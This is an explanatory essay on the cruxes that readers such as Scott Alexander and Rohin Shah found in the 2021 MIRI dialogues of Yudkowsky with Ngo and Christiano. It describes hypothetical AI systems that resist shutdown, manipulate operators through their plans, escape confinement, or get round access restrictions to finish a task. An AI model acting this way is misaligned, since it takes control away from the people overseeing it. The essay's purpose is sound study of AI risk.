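# What outside readers identified as the cruxes of the 2021 Yudkowsky dialogues with Ngo and Christiano

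## What were the 2021 dialogues, and who tried to find their cruxes?

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are a series of chat logs in which researchers argue over two questions: how hard it will be to make a very capable AI system do what people intend (the problem of AI alignment), and how suddenly such systems will become powerful. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, hosted the conversations between September and November 2021 and published the logs from November 2021 to February 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, takes part throughout, arguing the first question mainly with Richard Ngo and the second mainly with Paul Christiano.

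Neither pair reached agreement, and the logs are long and hard to follow. Several readers tried to identify the points on which the disagreements depended. The most prominent were Scott Alexander, who reviewed both debates on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and Rohin Shah, who summarised the Ngo debate for his Alignment Newsletter and also appears in the last log. Others did the same in the comments on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and on the Effective Altruism Forum.

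### The participants and their views

Yudkowsky had warned about superintelligent AI since the early 2000s. By 2021 the situation looked "incredibly grim" to him, according to an index page by MIRI, because he thought the field had made almost no progress on alignment and he had no promising idea for changing that. In the first log, a discussion with Ngo, he introduces himself to the group as someone who thinks alignment is "really actually quite extremely difficult".

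Ngo worked on the Futures team at OpenAI. He agreed that people would struggle to align an arbitrarily capable AI, but doubted that they would have to, since at some point AI systems would be doing most of the alignment work. He didn't claim to have a particular solution. He said he was uncertain how hard alignment would be and considered a broad range of difficulty possible, but thought the evidence from the previous decade pointed toward the easier end.

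Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI and in 2018 had written "Takeoff Speeds", an essay arguing that AI would transform the world through a series of visible intermediate stages. He had also proposed iterated amplification, in which people use many copies of a weaker AI system to help train a stronger one. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a summary of an earlier interview, describes him as relatively optimistic about this proposal. It also says that he wanted aligned systems that could compete with unaligned ones, while MIRI was more willing to settle for an AI with very narrow capabilities. Although Christiano expected gradual change, he still put the chance of sudden change at about one in three, according to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

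Shah, a DeepMind researcher, held views closer to Christiano's than to Yudkowsky's. In an earlier issue of his newsletter, *AN #80*, he wrote that MIRI's staff believed they had very strong arguments, while Christiano found the same arguments plausible but not strong evidence. Shah wrote that this greater uncertainty alone made Christiano much more optimistic, and that he himself agreed with most of Christiano's view.

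Nate Soares moderated the dialogues. He had joined MIRI in 2014 and become its executive director a year later, according to *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of a book he later wrote with Yudkowsky. He largely shared Yudkowsky's outlook and at several points explained it in his own words, so his summaries may not be a neutral record of what both sides said.

In his Astral Codex Ten review of the Ngo debate, Alexander listed what Ngo and Yudkowsky both accepted, at least for the sake of argument: that superintelligent AI is coming, perhaps soon and with little time to react; that it could destroy the world if it aimed to; and that AI systems are likely to malfunction catastrophically unless someone specifically designs them not to. He added that most of his readers would probably think both men crazy for accepting all this. The cruxes that outside readers identified are therefore disagreements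 between people who already take the danger seriously, and someone who rejects the shared assumptions disagrees with Ngo as well as Yudkowsky.

### The terms of the debate

A claim is a crux for a person if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the larger question. One side's crux may hardly matter to the other. Suppose a couple disagree about buying a house. She opposes it because she believes the street floods, and she would agree to buy it if a survey showed dry cellars, so flooding is her crux. He wants the house for its short commute and would put up with a wet cellar, so flooding is not a crux for him.

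The participants used the word "crux" themselves. Fourteen minutes into the first session, Ngo suggested that an AI might save the world by making faster progress on alignment than humans can. Yudkowsky answered that this would already require extreme levels of alignment, and Ngo replied that this seemed to be a crux for him. A few minutes later, Ngo asked whether it was a crux for Yudkowsky that AI systems could understand the world better than humans do while being much less inclined to act in it.

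Several other terms recur in the logs and in the commentary on them:

- *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can handle the range of intellectual problems that people can.
- *Consequentialist cognition* is thinking that searches for actions by their expected results. Yudkowsky holds that any AI able to do something decisive must work this way and that such thinking is dangerous by default. The phrase has nothing to do here with the moral theory of the same name.
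- A *pivotal act* is an action, taken with the first powerful AI, that stops anyone else from destroying the world with a later one. Yudkowsky's stock illustration is a swarm of tiny machines that melts every GPU, the type of chip on which AI systems run. He says he does not actually plan this and uses it to convey the amount of power required.
- *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from modest effects to overwhelming ones. Christiano expects a continuous takeoff, with effects that grow through visible intermediate stages. Yudkowsky expects a discontinuous one, in which decisive capability arrives with little visible build-up. Many writers say "slow" and "fast", though Christiano's slow version still ends with the world economy doubling within a year.
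- *Tool AI* and *agent AI* are Alexander's labels. A tool does one kind of task without general planning, as a chess engine does, and an agent plans toward goals in the world.
- The *hypothetical planner* is Ngo's imagined system that outputs plans for situations described to it and does not carry them out.
- *Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that makes better AI, which then does that research better.
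- An *overhang* is unused potential that a small change can release all at once.

### The format and order of the logs

MIRI set up several private channels on the chat service Discord and invited people to argue there. The note at the top of the first log calls the transcripts a complete record of those channels. The editors corrected typos and a few confusing sentences, added paragraph breaks and links, and moved some messages so that replies followed the messages they answered. They removed nothing of substance except the names of people who preferred not to be cited. Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited and posted the series, and Matthew Graves helped with the formatting (Bensinger, *2021 MIRI Conversations*). The logs also reproduce emails and shared documents with margin comments, so parts of them are more considered than live chat.

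Yudkowsky wrote in a preface that, on rereading his exchange with Ngo, he thought he looked evasive. Ngo had arrived with questions, while Yudkowsky had arrived with guesses about where Ngo was likely to be stuck and wanted to address those. He believed he had eventually answered most of the questions, often well after Ngo asked them and sometimes in a later segment. Anyone who takes each message as a reply to the one above it will misread the early exchanges.

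MIRI's index lists twelve logs, in roughly the order in which the conversations took place.

| Dates in 2021 | Main speakers | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 5–12 September | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Whether anyone can align an AI strong enough for a pivotal act |
| 14 September | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Whether "consequentialism" helps to predict what such an AI will be like; how governments will respond |
| 14–15 September | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky's criticisms of "Takeoff Speeds", then a live debate |
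| 18–20 September | Soares, Jaan Tallinn, Yudkowsky | How an AI might come to turn on its makers; Soares's restatement of Ngo's critique |
| 20–21 September | Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Yudkowsky | Takeoff, styles of forecasting, and the role of computing power |
| 21–22 September | Carl Shulman, Yudkowsky | Extending trend lines; the economic effects of AI |
| 22–24 September | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | Whether early prototypes have small effects; concrete predictions |
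| 23 September – 2 October | Many | General rules of thumb for forecasting technology |
| 25 September | Ngo, with comments from others | Ngo's own case for optimism |
| 4 October | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Shallow and deep thinking, and what a pivotal act requires |
| 19 October – 27 November | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Near-term predictions; the evolution of human intelligence |
| 6–14 November | Shah, Yudkowsky | Why alignment may generalise less readily than capability |

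Ngo had spent much of the debate questioning Yudkowsky's views, so he wrote his document of 25 September to put forward more positive beliefs of his own, as he explains in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. Readers who stop at the first log see far more of Yudkowsky's position than of Ngo's.

The index also includes two essays on a side dispute. In the first, Yudkowsky uses a fictional dialogue to attack Cotra's "biological anchors" method, which estimates when AGI will arrive by comparing the computation needed to train it with quantities from biology. Holden Karnofsky defends the method in the second.

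The last logs appeared at the end of February 2022, and an open question session on LessWrong closed the series. Yudkowsky, Ngo, Christiano, Soares and Shah all invited questions, and the organisers named Wednesday 2 March as the most likely day for answers. The discussion page, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, drew 199 comments. The first questioner started from a passage in which Ngo doubted that more debate with Yudkowsky would be productive, because it would probably run into the same underlying disagreements. Ngo suggested that people instead try to inhabit Yudkowsky's worldview and rederive its conclusions, in the hope of finding clearer cruxes. After months of discussion, Ngo, one of the two main participants in the alignment debate, did not think the participants had identified its cruxes.

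### The outside readings

Commentary started while MIRI was still releasing the logs. By 25 November 2021, Bensinger was collecting extracts from the public discussion of the second Ngo log, and he later printed these extracts at the start of the final one. They come from Yudkowsky and Ngo, who had continued arguing in public, so the comment threads contain further statements by both of them as well as readers' reactions.

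Alexander (2022) discussed the first Ngo log in *Practically-a-book review* on 18 January. His review is the most accessible of the readings, partly because he replaced much of the vocabulary. He uses "tool AI" and "agent AI" for what appear in the log as "pattern-matching" and "consequentialism", among other names. He presents Ngo's side as in some ways a restatement of an older argument by the researcher Eric Drexler, and he attributes to Ngo a sharper division between the two kinds of machine than Ngo drew in the chat.

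Shah's reading appeared the same month. He had founded the *Alignment Newsletter* in 2018 as a doctoral student at Berkeley, and it had over 2,600 subscribers by May 2022. Issue 171 is titled "Disagreements between alignment 'optimists' and 'pessimists'", and the audio edition, Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #171* (2022), is dated 23 January. The issue covers the same log as Alexander's review but much more briefly, setting out Yudkowsky's argument and Ngo's objections as numbered steps. In a separate section, Shah gives his own opinion of where he and Yudkowsky disagree.

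Alexander published his review of the Christiano debate on 4 April 2022, after an intervening one on biological anchors. It has the widest scope of the readings, covering Christiano's 2018 essay, Yudkowsky's criticisms of it, the live exchange, and arguments from the LessWrong comments. Alexander said he would summarise these as if they had all happened at once, so the review explains the positions well but is a poor guide to who was answering whom.

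A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum summarises the long group conversation about technology forecasting. A personal wiki page, Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, summarises the second Ngo log and Ngo's own document. The page's author found the second log frustrating because the speakers spent so much time on how to reason and so little on AI. He credited Soares with raising what he took to be the two main cruxes: whether AI too weak to be frightening could end the period of danger, and whether such AI will be around for a fairly long time, so that people can learn from it.

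### How to check a reading against the logs

Shah both summarised the dialogues as an outsider and took part in them. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), the final log, covers both roles. On 6 November 2021 Shah emailed a draft of his summary to Yudkowsky and Ngo and asked whether he had misrepresented them. Both sent corrections the same day, and Shah answered Yudkowsky's two days later. Also on 6 November, Shah and Yudkowsky began the chat that fills the rest of the log. Shah published the revised summary in the January 2022 newsletter, so Yudkowsky and Ngo had already corrected a draft of its account of their positions. The newsletter's readers could not see that draft or the objections to it until the log came out at the end of February. The only contact with a participant that Alexander's review of the Ngo debate records is a question he asked Yudkowsky about probabilities.

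The logs contain a second check, the running summaries that Ngo and Soares wrote in shared documents during the first debate. MIRI published these with the replies that other participants added. The summaries show what each man thought the other was claiming at the time, before any outside reader had interpreted the debate. They are also partisan, because each writer held one of the positions under discussion.

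In the preface to the first log, Yudkowsky asked readers not to describe any argument in the log as his main one, because he chooses what to say according to where the other person is stuck. The log is therefore better evidence of which arguments Ngo resisted than of which ones made Yudkowsky pessimistic.

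## Does solving hard problems require planning toward goals?

Ngo spent longest in the first log resisting the claim that an AI able to solve very hard problems will also be able to take over the world, unless someone takes special care. He and Yudkowsky argued about it through most of two sessions, on 5 and 8 September 2021. Yudkowsky thought, and Ngo doubted, that understanding the world and acting on it depend on the same kind of thinking, so that training for one tends to produce the other.

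### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky starts from the premise that solving a hard problem means finding an action, a design or a series of steps whose result scores well by some standard. If R(x) is what would happen if someone tried candidate x, and S is the standard, the problem is to find an x that makes S(R(x)) high. An engineer does this when she imagines a bridge design, works out how it would behave in a storm, and compares it with others on safety and cost. Ngo and Yudkowsky discuss the idea in these abstract terms because Yudkowsky had found that his usual terms confused people.

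He thinks stored rules are a poor substitute for the search because reality is complicated, so even a simple goal requires complicated behaviour. A rulebook that worked as well as a mind observing its surroundings would need an unmanageable number of entries of the form "if you see this, do that".

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps to improve its score. A hard task contains many subproblems, and Yudkowsky expects gradient descent to find one set of patterns that helps with all of them before it finds a separate solution for each. He cites human evolution, in which natural selection favored ancestors who were good at chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear power plants. He also says that a system trained only to drive red cars will be able to drive blue ones,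 because the two skills are almost the same.

To explain why the search is dangerous whatever its aim, Yudkowsky imagines a malfunctioning time machine that has no mind and emits whichever outputs will lead to the most paperclips. If its builders would otherwise switch it off, those outputs include ones that stop them. This is a fact about the world, so any sufficiently strong search for paperclips will find it too. The same is true of most other aims, since staying in operation helps achieve them.

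Soares added an analogy in his notes of 12 September. A plan that forces history into a narrow outcome has to correct its course when something gets in the way, and its parts have to work together like the light waves in a laser. A clumsy plan might trade five oranges for two apples and then those two apples for four oranges, for a net loss of one orange. Removing such waste makes a plan behave as if one consistent preference governed it, but the mathematics doesn't determine what that preference is for. People also want the plan to stop correcting its course in one case, when they decide to shut down or redirect the system. Yudkowsky called this a good analogy that expressed why he thinks *corrigibility*, the property of accepting correction from people, conflicts with the structure of a powerful planner.

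Yudkowsky did not claim that a safe design is impossible. When Ngo summarised him as saying that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", Yudkowsky objected that he meant only the present course and similar ones. He said that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that believes two plus two is five. He doubts that anyone will learn to build the unusual, safe kind of system before someone builds the ordinary kind.

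### Ngo's doubt

Ngo's doubt was about the earliest systems that surpass humans, not arbitrarily capable ones. He thought those early systems might be far better than humans at science while still lacking what he called agency, meaning large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods.

Ngo thought humans were a misleading model for AI because their history favoured agency so strongly. They evolved while trying to survive among rivals, in groups that rewarded the pursuit of power. They also face what he called the genomic bottleneck. A child inherits almost none of its parents' knowledge and must learn it again, which favours flexible learning. Yudkowsky accepted this point and later, in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, roughly estimated how much of the genome shapes the brain. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs with four possibilities each, or 750 megabytes.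 If 90% of that is junk and a tenth of the rest wires the brain, about 7.5 megabytes shape its 100 trillion connections. An AI need not start from so little, and its developers can train it on mathematics from the beginning.

Ngo also cited as evidence GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. He added that he would have been much less optimistic if language models had needed training on complex tasks in simulated environments before they could reason. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 was a mass of memorised shallow patterns and that this shallowness made it both harmless and limited.

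The participants spent much of the first session looking for a useful task that a system could do without the dangerous kind of thinking. Yudkowsky conceded more than short summaries of his view suggest. He thought it plausible that someone could build a superhuman, non-agentic prover of formal theorems, and said he would pursue that at once if a proof could save the world. He also thought that a system no brighter than a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, though he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

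Science looked worse to him than mathematics, partly because people have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. An AI scientist also has to model the real world to form hypotheses about it. Many kinds of science require experiments as well, and choosing an experiment is already planning, because it means searching for a set-up whose consequences will distinguish one hypothesis from another.

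Ngo answered that each of these comes in degrees. He said an AI that analyses particle collider data models the real world, but much less than a person who has to move through it. An agent trained on experiments lasting hours or days might reason very well over that span but lose track of its reasoning after a week, because it never needed a long memory. Yudkowsky thought the amount mattered less than the underlying faculty. He argued that anyone in the sixteenth century who could make one dose of an mRNA vaccine could make a hundred million. He also recalled that the language model Transformer-XL had learned to attend to about 380 units of text at a time and then coped with about 4,000. An increase of that size didn't surprise Ngo, though a hundredfold increase would have surprised him a little.

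In his document of 25 September, Ngo put the disagreement more generally, as one over whether a sharp line separates memorising patterns from general intelligence. He saw a continuous spectrum, because to memorise more patterns, a system has to start understanding them abstractly and inferring some from others. He noted that programs much less general than people had expected succeeded at chess, Go, StarCraft and protein folding. He expected this to continue until AI was superhuman at programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of science. He admitted that the success of the GPT models had shaped his view, so its fit with them was weaker evidence for it. Yudkowsky replied that one can accept the spectrum and still doubt that systems built like GPT will reach the far end of it. He could accept that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics,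 before the world ends, but he considered designing molecular machinery "legitimately" another order of problem.

Both men therefore accept that some superhuman work is safe, but they disagree about how difficult the work can be before it becomes unsafe. Beth Barnes, another participant, raised a problem for Ngo's side in a margin comment on his document. She thought it plausible that predicting the world and influencing it have much more in common than doing science and surviving among chimpanzees do. If so, the human case may understate how easily skill at science turns into skill at influencing the world. Ngo replied that Yudkowsky's position was too strong to be defended this way.

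A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that the whole exchange reflects a disagreement about how closely the traits of human minds are connected. In this reader's view, Ngo treats them as loosely connected, so that gradient descent can produce brilliance without a human-like wish for power, while Yudkowsky expects them to occur together unless someone works hard to separate them. The log supports that reading. Yudkowsky told Ngo that people who don't know how a skill works will imagine it to be more separable than it is, and Ngo replied that the same ignorance also leads people to lump different skills together.

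### Shah's numbered reconstruction

Shah put the debate into a form in which a reader can see which premise each objection attacks. He calls the result Yudkowsky's argument "in this dialogue", and so respects the request in Yudkowsky's preface. In the edition that the Alignment Newsletter Podcast recorded, the argument has four steps:

1. People will very probably keep improving AI until they reach AGI. Then either the world ends, or someone uses the AI for a pivotal act before a careless developer ends it.
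2. In both cases the AI must be producing plans that reshape the world. The simplest way to get such plans, and so the one that developers will find first, is to forecast events, weigh expected consequences, and look for obstacles and routes around them. Long lists of shallow rules, like those in current deep learning systems, are unlikely to be enough.
3. Developers select AI systems for doing impressive things, which will eventually select for this general kind of reasoning. The selection does not control which goals the plans serve, and most goals give a system reason to survive and to seek power in ways that would lead to human extinction. Catastrophe is therefore the default.
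4. None of the methods that people have suggested for avoiding this outcome seems to work.

Shah then lists Ngo's replies:

1. People might save the world with AI systems that lack world-destroying intelligence and agency, for example by having them do better alignment research. Such systems don't seem to need long-term plans in the real world.
2. A general AI might only state plans for a goal that people specify, without carrying them out.
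3. It seems possible to build consequentialist systems with constraints on their reasoning that reduce the risk.
4. It also seems possible to build systems whose primary aim is to produce plans with certain properties, such as corrigibility or deference to a user, and not only plans with certain outcomes.
5. People might coordinate to avoid using powerful or risky systems. Ngo was more hopeful about this than Yudkowsky, though they discussed it little.

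In Shah's account, Yudkowsky answers the first reply by saying that an AI capable enough to make a real difference to alignment research is almost certainly dangerous already. He answers the second by saying that the risk lies in the plan itself, because people may carry out a plan that they do not understand and that serves a goal they did not intend. Yudkowsky agrees that systems with constraints or deference could exist, but he thinks they are hard to build because these features tend to weaken the reasoning that makes the system useful. He thinks the first AGI will probably not have them.

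Ngo's first reply is the only one in which he denies that the AI has to be a powerful planner. In the next three, he accepts powerful planning and looks for a safe form of it, and the fifth would give people more time. Someone could therefore concede the whole argument about consequentialist cognition and still hold most of Ngo's position. Whether the first reply works depends on how powerful a pivotal act has to be.

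Shah's fourth item is much tidier than the exchange it is based on. In the log, Ngo suggests that an AI could learn "obedience" as a rough goal about as easily as a goal like making paperclips, and that suitable training might make it as strong as the human survival instinct. Yudkowsky asks whether Ngo means as strong as the human instinct to maximise genetic fitness. Evolution selected for fitness and produced creatures that want food, sex and status, which correlated with fitness in the past. He expects training for obedience to similarly produce an AI that wants things that correlated with obedience during training.

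The second half of Shah's step 2, about shallow rules, matches what Soares saw as close to the heart of the disagreement. Soares thought that systems that memorise shallow patterns would neither kill nor save anyone, and that the serious difficulties would begin after a shift to deeper, laser-like planning. He suspected that others thought this shift unlikely. He also admitted that GPT had surprised him and that shallow systems might keep surprising him.

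### Tool AI against agent AI

In his Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander asks whether people can keep making tools more powerful without turning them into agents. A chess engine, one of his examples of a tool, would not learn calculus however well it played. Alexander says Ngo "flirts with" Drexler's case for relying on tools. That case convinced Alexander when he first read it, but Yudkowsky's reply in the log changed his mind.

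This framing lets past results count as evidence. Alexander recalls that in 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat the best human chess players might give up chess for philosophy. Chess programs went on to beat everyone and still only played chess. Decades of similar results favour the tool side, so the dispute becomes whether that pattern can continue. Alexander adds that people cannot simply agree to use tools, because somebody else will build an agent, so the tool has to be good enough to prevent that.

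This framing can mislead, though, because Alexander's tool is narrow and does not plan, and a system can have either property without the other. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is narrow but plans constantly by searching through possible sequences of moves. GPT-3 covered almost every subject but did little planning. Ngo's proposed scientist is broad and does some planning. He told Yudkowsky that he had in mind a system that understands mathematics more deeply than people do, perhaps along with several sciences, and he treated agency as a matter of degree throughout. The fact that chess engines keep to chess is therefore little evidence that a broad scientific system would keep to its assigned work.

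In their later chat, Alexander and Yudkowsky discussed how to tell whether a system is consequentialist, and Yudkowsky used a blender as his example. A blender may be very good at blending apples, but it has no goal of doing so. Suppose it spat out oranges, got itself off the counter, broke open the produce drawer and blended the apples it found there, and then did the same in other houses with different obstacles. Yudkowsky would then say it had some consequentialism in it, because it kept reaching the same outcome from different starting points. By this test, he judged GPT-2 to be far less consequentialist than a human. He thought programs like AlphaGo were more consequentialist than people are most of the time, but only about something very narrow.

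Yudkowsky does not consider planning dangerous in itself. He told Alexander that even a general AI trained to play the video game Minecraft might be safe if its training environment exactly matched the environment of use and nothing it did there could harm the operators. The scoring would also have to capture everything they wanted, and the system could not exceed human-level generality. He knows of no task that would save the world and also meet these conditions.

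Alexander's labels also place the danger in the machine rather than in the plan. He says both sides use "consequentialist" to mean "agent-like", which is close to Ngo's usage. But Soares summarised Yudkowsky's view as "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition". A plan that reliably makes its owner rich and famous despite every obstacle is powerful whether it came from an agent, a text predictor or a time machine. Someone who thinks only in terms of tools and agents will look for hidden motives in the machine and may overlook a dangerous plan from a machine that has none.

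### The hypothetical planner

Ngo asked why a system could not produce plans the way the visual cortex recognises objects, without pursuing anything. Yudkowsky compared this to asking for water that is not wet, since a plan is a path toward some outcome. Ngo then refined the proposal to a planner that is given a hypothetical situation and a goal, and outputs a plan that would work in that situation. The plan serves the goal, but the system is not trying to achieve anything in its own surroundings.

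Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to agreement at this point. Yudkowsky said that the proposal made sense and that such a system would be somewhat less dangerous. But he warned that gradient descent might not produce a system that cares only about hypothetical cases, even if every training example were hypothetical. He also warned that an output that would kill or manipulate the operators in an imagined situation might do the same to the real people who read it. His larger point was that the planner is only a small change away from something worse, because it would plan for the real world if the real world were described to it as another hypothetical, with nothing else changed.

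Soares said many readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed that the two differ, but said the planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous system. A shell command is an instruction typed to a computer's operating system, and a single line can pass one program's text output to another program to execute. Someone could add that line without understanding the planner or giving it any new motive.

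That reply establishes that the planner already has the dangerous ability, but not how the planner uses it while nobody has added the line. Ngo pressed on this, asking whether developers could train a system to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. He also suggested that asking for only a short, high-level description might help. Yudkowsky answered that 1% is lethal in a system able to design molecular machines, and that an AI would not sort its thoughts into those two categories anyway. A short output did not reassure him either, because he thought the danger lies in how hard the system had to work to find the plan. He said he could write a program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!", and it would be perfectly safe because no difficult thinking had gone into it.

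Ngo still distinguished afterwards between doing consequentialist reasoning and being a consequentialist. In his summary, a system that tells people the best plan for a scenario does only the former. It becomes a consequentialist when it chooses what to say as a means to its own ends.

Alexander identifies two features that are supposed to make the planner safe. It can't carry out its plans itself, and it has no special interest in the real world. He thinks the first adds little safety, because people won't be able to understand a plan good enough to matter, and he thinks Ngo did not rely on it much. If the AI gives people a schematic for tiny machines, they can only try to check that the machines do what they asked for. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum was more hopeful, arguing that people could test a design in simulations and isolated laboratories even if they couldn't have invented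 it, and could withhold most facts about human beings from the AI. Another reader, on LessWrong, pointed out that the AI might also escape its confinement while it is still working on the plan, before there is anything to check.

### GPT-∞

Alexander added a test case that is not in the log. GPT-∞ is like GPT-3 except that it is infinitely good at continuing a text. A user gives it the opening of a paper that completely solves the alignment problem, and it writes the rest correctly. It only predicts text, so it looks like a pure tool. Then the user asks for an account of what a malevolent superintelligent agent would do in our present situation, and GPT-∞ can write that correctly too. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander concludes that GPT-∞ contains an accurate model of such an agent, and that connecting the model to an output device would turn GPT-∞ into the agent. He takes this to be what Yudkowsky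 meant by his remark about one line of shell command.

In some respects, a program that models an agent also contains one. If a program can predict a chess champion's move in any position, anyone can use it to play like the champion, whether or not its output is called a prediction. A perfect prediction of a superintelligent agent's next action could likewise be used as that action. But predicting the champion's moves does not give the program a goal of winning at chess, and GPT-∞ has no built-in tendency to produce the malevolent agent's actions rather than finish a recipe, because the prompt determines which character it imitates.

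Alexander recognises the difference and calls the case less bad than many others because the AI is not trying to add the missing line itself. The remaining worry is that gradient descent could add it without anyone intending it, if acting on the inner model would earn more reward than ordinary prediction. The infinite predictor example does not establish this empirical claim about training. It also assumes perfect prediction, which no existing model achieves. A weaker model may write a convincing story about a brilliant plan without being able to write the plan.

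In the log, Yudkowsky suspected that GPT-like systems would not approach superintelligence before a differently built system ended the world. He also thought that pursuing general ability by predicting text about deep reasoning would not help, because a system that succeeded would have acquired the dangerous ability anyway. GPT-∞ illustrates this second point. Alexander came away convinced that a system built to give answers can become an agent by accident, but he could not say whether the chance was 50% or 99%. When he asked Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky replied that a safety plan that seems 99% certain to work has perhaps a 50% chance in real life.

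### The cat and its visual cortex

Ngo and Yudkowsky used a cat as an example of a creature that pursues something without much explicit planning. Ngo observed that the visual cortex does impressive work by recognising patterns, without any obvious search for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky agreed and added that no animal is only a visual cortex. Ngo then tried to locate the cat's goal-seeking somewhere between seeing the mouse and moving its paws.

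Yudkowsky did not think a cat's apparent purpose in catching mice had one location. He explained to Ngo that when a cat misses a mouse, small parts throughout its brain change. Those parts later respond automatically, without any search at that moment. Their responses all tend toward catching mice because past successes and failures shaped them. The visual cortex is not part of this process to the extent that missing a mouse does not change it. Evolution, which built this arrangement, is another source of that apparent purpose.

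The cat example is a problem for the strategy of building an AI without a planner, because an engineer could inspect every component, find nothing that looks like planning, and still have a machine that reliably steers toward an outcome. It also gives Ngo some support, since the cat pursues mice competently in many different rooms without ever thinking about the wider world. Yudkowsky himself said that cats have bits and pieces of consequentialism, and that humans have spaceships partly because they do more explicit searching. This is a difference of degree, and Ngo's argument requires only that systems with a moderate degree of consequentialism can do useful science.

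Alexander found the neuroscience uninteresting but took an idea about willpower from the passage. He suggested that the brain may weigh a craving against a considered plan the way it weighs two restaurants, by how well each kind of option has turned out before. His review therefore does not use the cat to test the division between tools and agents, although the cat fits neither category well.

### Are people consequentialists?

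Yudkowsky's argument relies on humans as the one known example of general intelligence, so some readers asked whether humans fit his description. Ngo first raised the point in the dialogues when he suggested that following rules is a natural way for minds to work. Yudkowsky replied that if so, bureaucracies would be much more efficient. A LessWrong commenter disagreed, arguing that books of regulations work surprisingly well and that most people are terrible at reasoning about ethics by consequences, if they do it at all. Another commenter took up Yudkowsky's use of the mathematician John von Neumann as an example of a brilliant mind that had become more coherent. The commenter noted that von Neumann overate, drove recklessly and was terrified of dying, which hardly suggests that he weighed his actions against a consistent set of preferences.

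Someone replied to the first commenter that nobody had called humans perfect consequentialists. The reply's author argued that people can steer the future only because the parts of their minds, taken together, somewhat resemble consequentialism. In the same way, nobody updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, but people form accurate beliefs to the extent that they come near it. This repeated what Yudkowsky had told Ngo on 8 September, that humans contain fragments of consequentialism and that their actions succeed only insofar as those fragments imitate the real thing. The commenter then explained that he agreed with Yudkowsky's overall position and had objected only to the argument about bureaucracies.

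Jaan Tallinn, who took part in later logs, gave a different explanation for why humans follow rules. In his account, people prefer the agents around them to follow rules because such agents are easier to predict and trust, even if they are somewhat less competent. Human rule-following would then reflect what people want from one another and be little evidence of how minds naturally work.

The defence based on partial resemblance is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test. If all success counts as resemblance to consequentialism, no successful human or machine can be a counterexample. Soares accepted something like this and wrote that the corresponding point about accurate beliefs was "supposed to feel like a fairly tautological claim". The claim could still be wrong about how much resemblance a given piece of scientific work requires, and about whether that much resemblance also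 brings manipulation and resistance to shutdown. Ngo argued that people deviate from the consequentialist ideal in many ways, so early AI systems could be superhuman and still deviate from it in ways their developers choose. Yudkowsky thought such deviations already begin to fade at the level of Einstein or von Neumann.

### Language-model agents in 2025 and 2026

GPT-3 could only continue a text. By 2025, developers were also running language models as agents that receive a task, use tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, read the results and decide what to do next. Developers also train these models on whether they complete the task, which is the kind of selection for results that Yudkowsky described. These agents are therefore more directly relevant to the dispute than anything either man could point to in 2021.

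Someone who holds Ngo's 2021 position can point out that language models learned to discuss mathematics and science by predicting text, and only later learned to pursue long tasks, through training aimed at that ability. Ngo had said he would be less optimistic if the order were reversed. He had also said that systems would lack the skills their training did not reward, and that understanding would deepen gradually. On this interpretation, developers have considerable control over how agentic a system becomes, and a very knowledgeable system need not have goals of its own.

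On Yudkowsky's view, the same history shows that a text predictor was only a short step from an agent. Developers turned the predictor into an agent because an agent is more useful. The program that passes a model's output to a browser is a slightly longer version of the one-line shell command he had described, and the agent could plan with everything the model had learned from text. His expectation that transformers trained like GPT-3 would not be the route to AGI looks weaker now that agents built on language models do so much. But he had said he could be wrong, and developers have since added training on task completion to the method he doubted.

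Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares have since complained that a theory cannot be tested if it makes predictions only about superintelligent systems. This objection can be raised against Soares's notes where he places the real difficulties after a change that has yet to happen. Other parts of the argument do have implications for present systems. If training for results selects for general search, an agent trained on ordinary research tasks should sometimes get around an obstacle in a way that nobody rewarded, for example by evading an access restriction to finish its work. Yudkowsky's side would count such a case as evidence that training had selected for general search. Ngo's side could ask whether the agent pursued anything beyond its assigned task, and whether a change in training removed the behaviour without making the agent worse at research.

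## Does the argument depend on a pivotal act?

Ngo's most direct objection was that people might get through the dangerous period with AI too weak to take over the world. Whether they could depends on what the AI would have to do, which for Yudkowsky was a pivotal act. Alexander treats Yudkowsky's reasoning on this as the starting point for the rest of the first log. MIRI also mentions pivotal acts first in its summary of that log.

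### Yudkowsky's reasoning

Ngo and Yudkowsky reached the subject of pivotal acts within ten minutes, after Ngo asked what kinds of AI Yudkowsky had in mind when he called alignment difficult. Yudkowsky answered that even if many social problems go well, he expects very few groups to have AGI for only three months to two years. During that time, those groups can choose not to scale their systems far enough to destroy the world. He expects the code to eventually reach so many people that someone scales it up anyway, so one of the first groups has to use its AGI to prevent this. He thinks the task must be beyond unaided humans, because otherwise people could do it now, and he knows of no act they could carry out now that would work.

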